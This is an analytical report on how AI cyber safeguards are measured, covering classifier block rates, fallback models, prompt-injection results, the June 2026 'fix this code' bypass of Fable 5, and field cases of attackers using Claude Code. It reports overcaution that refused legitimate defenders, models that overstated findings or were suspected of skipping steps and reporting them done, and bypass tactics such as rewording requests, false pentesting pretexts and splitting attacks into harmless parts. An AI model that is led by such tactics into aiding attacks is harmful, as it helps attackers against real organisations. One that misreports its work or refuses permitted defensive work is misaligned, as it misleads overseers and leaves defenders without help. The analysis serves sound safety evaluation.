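Blocks fell again with the next release, Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing it had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks doesn't establish this, because a developer could get the same drop by making the classifier less strict with everyone, including attackers. A convincing test would run both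 versions on the same prompts and measure the share of harmful requests and the share of legitimate requests that each version blocks.

Percentages of all traffic can also hide how often a particular group is blocked. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the safeguards could have triggered in every one of those sessions while the overall rate stayed below 5%.

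A high catch rate may also apply to only one kind of attack. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

### When a weaker model answers instead

A user whose request to Fable is blocked may still get help from a fallback model. A test would miss that help if it counted the block as a refusal, and would miss the block if it attributed every reply to Fable. Researchers need to record which model replied, and then judge the reply.

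Anthropic's classifiers fired across all its tests of offensive cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The classifiers block a lot of ability. In one test, models tried to write exploits from known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's usual protections in place. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

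The fallback model, Opus 4.8, could still help an attacker, though. Without safeguards, it did somewhat better than its predecessor on most of the cyber tests Anthropic ran, and the older Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved RAND's attack challenges. Opus 4.8 has its own refusal training, so much of the protection now depends on which requests it refuses.

A classifier can turn a refusal into an answer by passing a request that the main model would have refused to a fallback model that answers it. In an invented example, Fable alone refuses 90 of 100 malicious requests and writes working code for 8. With the safeguards on, the classifier blocks 95 of the 100, and the fallback model refuses 76 of those and writes working code for 10. If Fable refuses the other 5, the safeguards have raised effective assistance from 8% to 10%, though the weaker model's programs might be less dangerous.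 Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem in its automated audit, where Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

The fallback model may also be easier to attack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works for an honest user. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios. With the product's protections against prompt injection off, the stronger of the attacker's two versions succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Fable answered 2,826 requests itself, and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled about 64% of the total. All the successful attacks came from Opus 4.8's responses. With the protections on, the overall success rate fell to 12.80%.

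paddo argues that the safeguards send the riskiest-looking requests to the less robust model. The attack results fit this, but they don't show that Fable would have resisted the attacks that Opus 4.8 fell for. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests and left Fable with the easy ones. On another prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often against the fallback model (0.06%) and Fable itself (0.07%). Running the coding attacks against Mythos 5.1 with no fallback would help settle the question.

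### The cost to ordinary programming

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and graphics processors. None involves cybersecurity, according to paddo. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The gap may be smaller for users of the released Fable 5.1 if its safeguards are more precise than those in the tested version.

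Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the two scores are independent, the gap is about 1.8 times the standard error of their difference, so chance could account for some of it. A real loss is still plausible because Anthropic identifies a cause and other tests have found similar losses.

Mercor, which runs a software-engineering test called APEX-SWE, retested Fable 5 when it returned in July with the additional classifier. The model scored 54.8%, down about 10 points from June and about halfway between its June score and the 45.3% scored by Opus 4.8. One would expect this result if Opus 4.8 had done about half the tasks and those tasks were of average difficulty. Mercor found almost no change on professional-services tasks, so the drop in performance mainly affected programmers.

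The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities and found no refusals or blocks. Anthropic classes such fixes as benign. The result may differ from Mercor's because the companies used different tasks, or because different classifiers were running during their tests.

How much the safeguards appear to reduce performance also depends on how testers score blocked tasks. On two other benchmarks, according to paddo, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for every task that triggered the safeguards. These scores reflect what customers get from the product but underestimate the model's skill.

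### Attempts by hired testers

Anthropic also paid outside companies to look for ways around Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it got one by combining material from Fable 5.1, mostly of kinds Anthropic's policy allows, with the work of a less capable model.

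Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated this weakness in 2024 with combinations of safe models. Anthropic predicts that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided, but in the 2024 experiment the weak models did much worse alone. Trajectory Labs could test the prediction by giving the second model the same four tasks without Fable's contributions.

Two other companies tested Fable 5.1's safeguards and found few weaknesses. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones. These results are good evidence that the safeguards resist moderate effort, though somebody with months to work or a new method might do better.

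Anthropic summarises such findings with a severity scale for jailbreaks and says it has found no critical one for Fable 5.1. The scale, which Anthropic published in July as an early draft, runs from 0 to 4 and combines four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
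- how easily attackers could find it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other ratings. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

This is a much better measure of effective assistance than a count of refusals, since it measures what the attacker gains. But a jailbreak's severity can fall as open-weight models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. A developer also has an incentive to rate other models highly, because that makes jailbreaks of its own model seem less severe.

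### How far outsiders can check the results

Anthropic doesn't release most of the prompts it uses for these tests, so nobody else can check the labels or repeat the measurements. But publishing the prompts would let developers train models on them, as may have happened with CyberSecEval.

The tests also change between system cards. For the September card, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attack test, added seven and upgraded the software that checks for cheating. It then reran the test on four models, so readers can compare the results within that card but not with those in earlier cards. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier results labelled as having reasoning off came from runs with reasoning on.

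Models may also recognise a test. Anthropic studied an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's activations into words. In some cases, the model seemed to believe that its surroundings were fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. If this happened often in the Claude Code test, the model might refuse a larger share of real requests than the 90.3% suggests, though suspicion of a test can also make a model behave better.

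A company that sells a model benefits when its safeguards look strong and seldom annoy customers. Anthropic did publish several unflattering results, including the 56.87% success rate for prompt injections and the finding that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone. The favourable results are less convincing than these, because outsiders can't see which tests a company left out.

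Even accurate test results may not explain why a developer released a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with most of Anthropic's risk judgements but complains that they rest on "vibes", and wants the company to state which results would have crossed its thresholds. The criticism is mainly about risks other than hacking, but it also applies to safeguards. If developers set limits on missed attacks and false refusals before testing, and published them, readers could see whether a released model had met them.

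Independent tests avoid the conflict of interest. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index combines four public evaluations, including a version of CyberSecEval, with a new test of whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the refusals count for more.

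Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by a model from blocks by the API, the interface other software uses to reach the model. The distinction matters because the index tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A closed model could therefore score higher than an open-weight one even if its own refusal training were worse. The comparison is still fair for someone who wants to know what an attacker would face.

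The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. It therefore provides little information about penetration testing and other dual-use work, where developers find it hardest to decide what to block.

Safeguards can hinder independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private prompts because they didn't want Anthropic to keep them for 30 days.

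## The "fix this code" case of June 2026

In June 2026, an outside test of Claude Fable 5's safeguards led to the model's removal from the market for more than two weeks. Researchers at Amazon found that the model refused to review insecure code but agreed to repair it, which revealed much the same information. Government officials, Anthropic and security experts disagreed about how serious this was and whether a safeguard should try to stop it.

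### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings on a White House call about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy described the bypass to Bessent but said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models. Amazon had already notified Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion.

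At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said officials gave no details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, and so covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

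*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response, and one blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials hadn't told it what was wrong.

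The controls are weak evidence of how serious the bypass was. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether officials were acting on objective security concerns. The Commerce Department had never used this legal power before. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

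In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official says they checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". But showing that a bypass works doesn't establish that it gives attackers anything new.

### What the researchers asked Fable to do

Most public information about the bypass comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

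According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

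The planted flaws are a better test of skill than the public vulnerabilities because they are new, so a model has to find them itself. With a public vulnerability, it may only be reproducing a repair from its training data.

This case resembles the paired-request experiments described earlier, but with fewer controls. The two requests differ in both their wording and the answer they call for, and Moussouris doesn't say how often the researchers repeated them. One confirmed case proves that Fable 5 could refuse to look for flaws and then reveal them in a repair, but it doesn't show how often this happens, which difference between the requests mattered, or whether the second request would work on harder code.

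The word "security" may have triggered the refusal. SC Media reported that when Fable 5 launched, the security researcher Matt Suiche complained that even asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Both cases could be explained by safeguards that react more to security vocabulary than to what the model is about to produce. Two anecdotes can't establish this, but Anthropic could test it by submitting the same code with requests that differ only in that vocabulary.

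People can also disagree about which of Fable's two responses was the mistake. The refusal was wrong if the public should be able to use the model to find vulnerabilities; otherwise, the safeguards should have blocked the repair. Moussouris called the repair "the model working as intended". Anthropic described it as routine defensive work, but also as a borderline case inside the safety margin that its classifiers should block. By Anthropic's own rules, the safeguards missed something they should have stopped, even if it did little harm.

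### Did the bypass give attackers anything new?

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios' sources made the narrower claim that Amazon had reached dangerous portions of the Mythos model. They also said at least five other companies had called officials, which isn't the same as finding a workaround.

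The public descriptions support the narrower claim at most. Mythos became known for finding several vulnerabilities and linking them into an attack without human help. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the bypass Moussouris described didn't unlock this ability. A request to repair a file doesn't cover the other steps of an attack.

A small bypass could still be concerning, because only the safeguards keep Mythos's abilities from the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable might pose risks large enough to prompt government intervention. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, Amazon's result was a warning that someone who tried harder might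 get much further.

Anthropic replied that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it named in its test of the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with these pieces of code.

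The comparison is less informative about other code because these vulnerabilities were so easy to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable's underlying model finds 95% of easy flaws and 40% of hard ones, while the best alternative finds 95% and 5%. A bypass that works on all code would then let someone find no more easy flaws than the alternative does, but 40% of hard ones instead of 5%. A test on easy flaws couldn't distinguish this bypass from one that works only on easy code.

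A better test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models miss. If Fable 5 repaired those flaws when asked to "fix this code", the government's concern would look much stronger. If the safeguards stopped it, Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor would be more convincing. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but gives no results from such a test.

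Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Amazon's bypass was narrow, so it is consistent with that claim, but it shows that a lot of testing for broad failures can leave a very simple narrow one in place.

About 100 security professionals, including people from Nvidia, Adobe and Google, took Anthropic's side in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders already used other models for the same work.

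Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of what defenders need but little evidence of what the researchers found. Its general claim also goes further than Anthropic's. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and argues only that the bypass didn't give users that advantage.

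If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass that took Fable 5 off the market would rate 0 on the severity scale that Anthropic published in July. But a rater who tried the same request on harder code might rate it higher.

### Why a repair gives away the flaw

Suppose a program copies a visitor's input into a space that holds 100 characters without checking the input's length. To repair the program, a model has to notice that the check is missing and add it in the right place. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can work out what was wrong from the added check, even if the model never mentions security.

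Programmers also want a test that confirms the repair. A useful test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, so here it would have to include a message longer than 100 characters. Anyone with the test therefore knows where the flaw is and how to trigger it, though turning that into a working exploit may still take a lot of skill or be impossible.

Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build exploits from a security patch and gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation. Moussouris concluded that the behaviour in Amazon's report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence. She is right that a safeguard can't hide every unknown flaw and still let the model repair them, but a developer can allow some repairs and block others.

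A model could repair code only when the user has already identified the flaw. This would give an attacker little new information, but defenders would lose help with flaws that nobody has noticed, where a capable model could be most useful.

Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. This fits the idea of measuring added help but is hard to put into practice. A classifier often can't tell from the request alone how well hidden a flaw is, so it would have to judge the model's answer. The boundary would also move whenever another company released a better model.

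Developers can also limit what users get back. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. A patch still reveals the flaw, but a user without direct access to the model can't go on to ask it for an exploit.

### The added classifier and its cost

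While the model was offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording doesn't make clear whether the classifier had reduced the risk or officials had overestimated it.

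Anthropic says the new classifier blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Even a perfect block might not have kept the information in Amazon's report from a user. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 or its safeguards refused, the user could have received much the same help. The classifier would be more useful against flaws that Fable 5 can find but Opus 4.8 can't.

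Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The 99% figure also applies to a defender who submits the same code with the same three words, unless something else in the conversation, such as the steps that followed the repair, distinguishes the defender from an attacker.

The block was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published policy. In July, the company listed fixing "simple or already identified" vulnerabilities as benign work that its classifiers weren't meant to block. The repairs in Amazon's report seem to fit that description. Anthropic would count such blocks as part of the safety margin, but a programmer fixing a bug for legitimate reasons still gets the weaker model.

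The Mercor and Endor Labs tests described earlier give mixed evidence on how much the classifier hinders legitimate work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that the slowdown she had predicted had happened. She argued that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, while attackers could keep using GPT-5.5 and other models. She gave no figures for how much work the classifier had disrupted.

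The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment covers the safeguards Amazon had bypassed, which supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But Anthropic reported the assessment without any figures, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a weak spot.

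### Anthropic allows the search for flaws

Anthropic relaxed the rule in July with the release of Claude Opus 5, which lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic said that finding bugs is a core part of developing secure software and that the change would help hobbyists as well as professional engineers. The company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek.

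The change seems to have reduced protection only slightly elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 blocked far fewer defensive searches of source code than Fable 5 did, but only slightly fewer searches of compiled binaries. Its classifiers also caught nearly the same share of harmful requests overall.

Anthropic extended the rule to Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The classifiers should now allow a request to review source code for security issues, which Fable 5 had refused in Amazon's test. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted the model after researchers got similar information by asking for the code to be fixed. Exploit generation remains blocked for ordinary users, so the safeguards are now meant to stop people from using flaws rather than from finding them.

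Blocking only searches of binaries makes sense for a company's private software because attackers often lack the source code. It doesn't work for open-source software, which anyone can download and which Amazon's researchers used in their test.

Anthropic defends allowing some vulnerability finding by citing the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly. That view assumes that whoever finds a flaw reports it. An attacker who finds one with Fable 5.1 has no reason to report it, so defenders benefit only if they find the same flaw and patch it before the attacker uses it.

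## Field records: attackers who were helped and defenders who were refused

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote or chose the requests. Field records show what happened when real attackers and defenders asked for help, though under uncontrolled conditions. They include both errors a safeguard can make, helping attackers and refusing defenders, and the two have much the same cause. A model that sees only the text of a request may help an attacker who writes like a security consultant, and may refuse a defender who has to paste in an attacker's commands.

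### Two reports from 2025

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), a criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code looked for ways into networks, collected passwords and broke in. It also made decisions, such as which data to steal and how much ransom to ask for.

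A smaller case in the same report is better evidence of uplift. Someone with only basic coding skills used Claude to write ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person couldn't have built or debugged the main parts without Claude. If so, the seller depended on the model's help, though the buyers could probably have got ransomware from someone else.

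The second report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), describes a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, about 1% to 14% of the total time. But the most important decisions can take little time, and the group also had to build the software that coordinated the agents.

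Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It overstated its findings, presented public information as important discoveries and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

To get Claude to take part, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. These tactics combined two problems from the theories described earlier, hidden intent and harmful programs made of harmless parts. Anthropic caught the group because the activity went on for so long, which suggests that the pattern across many requests revealed the attacks when individual requests had not.

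The report doesn't give the number of requests Claude refused, so we can't calculate a refusal rate for the operation. The operators had to persuade Claude, so some early requests may have failed.

### The cases of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated work the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares three of them with the 2025 cases.

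| Operation | Organisations targeted | Results that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 | Ransom demands, some above $500,000 |
| Espionage linked to the Chinese state, 2025 | About 30 | A handful of confirmed break-ins |
| Espionage linked to the Russian state, 2026 | More than 20 | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, 2026 | About 50 | Stolen student and citizen records, and access to a retailer's systems |
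| One French-speaking political activist, 2026 | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

None of the 2026 operations depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic thinks AI mainly changed their cost and speed. For example, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic tried to judge the uplift in each case by how much AI added to the operation's speed, scale and depth. It had no comparison group, so it relied on its investigators' view of what similar attackers could do before. The randomised trials are better evidence that agents make people more effective, but the field cases show that attackers have used such agents successfully against real organisations, which the trials couldn't.

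Several attackers used other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense. Other attackers switched to a victim's keys after breaking in. The traffic then looks to the developer like the legitimate customer's own. Stolen keys could also weaken vetted access, because an attacker with a vetted customer's key might get that customer's permissions. One attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access.

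The clearest refusal in the report involved a propaganda operation, not a hacking one. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected those people, but Claude also wrote scripts, contracts and social media posts for the same operation.

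Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Fable was available for only a little over two of the nine months. The attackers may also not have needed it, since they did a good deal with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

### What developers don't see

A developer sees only the use of its own models and reports only the misuse it detects. An attacker who asks only a few small questions, or who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, will probably never appear in a report. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or novel, and says they aren't typical.

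This makes the reports a poor guide to how well refusals work. Suppose 100 attackers try a model. Refusals make 70 give up, the other 30 get help, and the developer detects 10 of those 30. Every attacker in the developer's report got help, even though refusals stopped most of those who tried. The report would look the same if refusals had stopped only 10 attackers and the developer had detected 10 of the other 90.

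Evidence from attackers' own machines avoids part of this bias. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that investigators recovered from a compromised server. The attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for tasks that looked like authorised penetration testing but were part of real break-ins. Disguising an attack as legitimate security work is evidently a problem for OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

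Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, seems to describe the same attacker and puts the number of breached companies at 14. If the attacker really had so little skill, the case supports the conclusion from RAND's second test that an agent can carry a novice through an attack. But recovered logs are biased too, because careless attackers are the most likely to leave them behind, and Fadilpašić notes that this one left gaping holes. Complete session logs could also show how often each model refused and what the attacker did next, which developers' reports rarely include.

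Outside researchers found another campaign in autumn 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that a hacker's agents began trying to break into more than 1,200 websites on 25 September and breached about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Claude Code, or roughly $50 per company breached.

At that price, an attacker can afford to fail more than nine times out of ten. The use of two developers' models also resembles the earlier experiment with combinations of safe models. How much Claude's refusals could have mattered depends on which model did which tasks. If DeepSeek's models could have done everything, stricter refusals by Claude might only have changed how much the hacker spent.

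### Refusals and code in ordinary chats

The attackers' records contain little about ordinary users who get a refusal and ask again. *WildCode Revisited* uses WildChat, a public archive of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers kept the conversations in which ChatGPT wrote a block of code, 82,843 of 837,989, or about one in ten. To study what users wanted, they removed the code, checked the language of the remaining text and kept the 34,478 conversations in English. They separated each conversation's first response from later ones, which makes it possible to find cases where ChatGPT first refused and later wrote code.

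The collection leaves out most conversations in which ChatGPT refused every time, because they contain no code from the model, but it includes those in which ChatGPT refused at first and later wrote code. Suppose 100 conversations start with a refusal and 20 of them end with code. The collection would keep those 20 and lose nearly all the others, so it would look as if almost everyone who asked again succeeded. The collection can prove that some refusals are temporary, but estimating how many would require the refusals in the full archive.

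Many of these refusals may also have had nothing to do with malicious code, since most people who ask ChatGPT for a program aren't attackers. About three quarters of the conversations used versions of GPT-3.5, so the results describe long-obsolete models. The more lasting finding is that conversations with Python code contained 2.6 snippets of it on average, which the researchers take as a sign that users often ask for revisions.

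### Students defending live systems

Defenders' experiences are harder to find in developers' reports, because nobody has to investigate when a legitimate user gives up. The best systematic record is the contest study by Campbell and colleagues. Its 2,390 requests came from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where professional attackers target the students' systems. The overall refusal rate across three models from 2024 was 12.2%. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%.

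| Kind of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Without any of these words | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as membership of the defending team | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
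| Log analysis | 0% |

The difference between 30.5% and 11.2% is large, but some of it may come from the tasks, because the researchers compared different requests rather than two wordings of the same one. Their abstract describes the neutral requests as "semantically equivalent", which this comparison doesn't establish.

Alarming words also explain only a small share of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the listed words, and that those requests account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals were for requests without any of those words.

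Campbell and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured accuracy by the chance that a classifier ranks a refused request above an answered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that used only the listed words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The researchers infer that models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, which a defender can't easily avoid by choosing milder words.

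Most surprisingly, the models refused requests more often when users claimed to be authorised. To test whether the claims caused the refusals, the researchers used a language model to rewrite requests without them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones that the models had refused. If the researchers didn't also resend requests that the models had answered, part of the fall could be due to chance, since a model may answer a refused request on a second attempt even if the wording is the same.

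The study's highest rate, 50%, is for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation. This group seems to contain only about ten requests, judging from the other published rates, so the figure means very little.

The labels are unreliable. A script counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm unable to", "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". The last two could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The refusal rate for malware analysis is therefore probably too high, and the rate for requests with alarming words may be too.

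Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The script had labelled 50% of them as refusals, but the researchers found only 35%, and the script agreed with them on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that 65 of the script's 100 refusals were real and that it missed five others. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper limits. That doesn't follow for the overall rate, because the sample contained far more labelled refusals than the full set did. Applying the same error rates to all 2,390 responses gives

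12.2% × 0.65 + 87.8% × 0.05 ≈ 12.3%

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the overall rate may be about right even though a third of the responses labelled as refusals weren't refusals. This estimate is rough because the sample had only five missed refusals.

The study also does not show how much the refusals hurt the students. The researchers mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its contest score but report no result. They worry more about autonomous defensive agents, because a student can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, while an agent might skip the step and report that it has finished. That is plausible, but they tested only single requests from people.

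### Investigators blocked after a real attack

Hugging Face ran into the same problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's test agents. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' services. The work required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face says using AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

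Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the first models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face's later report that they "refused a large part of that work". It is unclear from the reports whether the models themselves refused or classifiers blocked the requests. Hugging Face mentions the providers' guardrails, which could mean either.

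It is also unclear how much harm the refusals did. Bianco (2026) says in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its disclosure. The first attempts must have taken some time, but the company's AI-assisted monitoring had already detected the intrusion. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in the switch, because the attack data and stolen passwords never left its own systems.

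Hugging Face was plainly entitled to study an attack on its own systems, so the case is evidence of a false refusal. It is much weaker evidence for the argument some people have used it to make, that safeguards hold back defenders while attackers do as they like. When Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that no usage policy had bound the attacker, it didn't yet know who the attacker was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test. No criminal had got round a refusal or chosen an unrestricted model.

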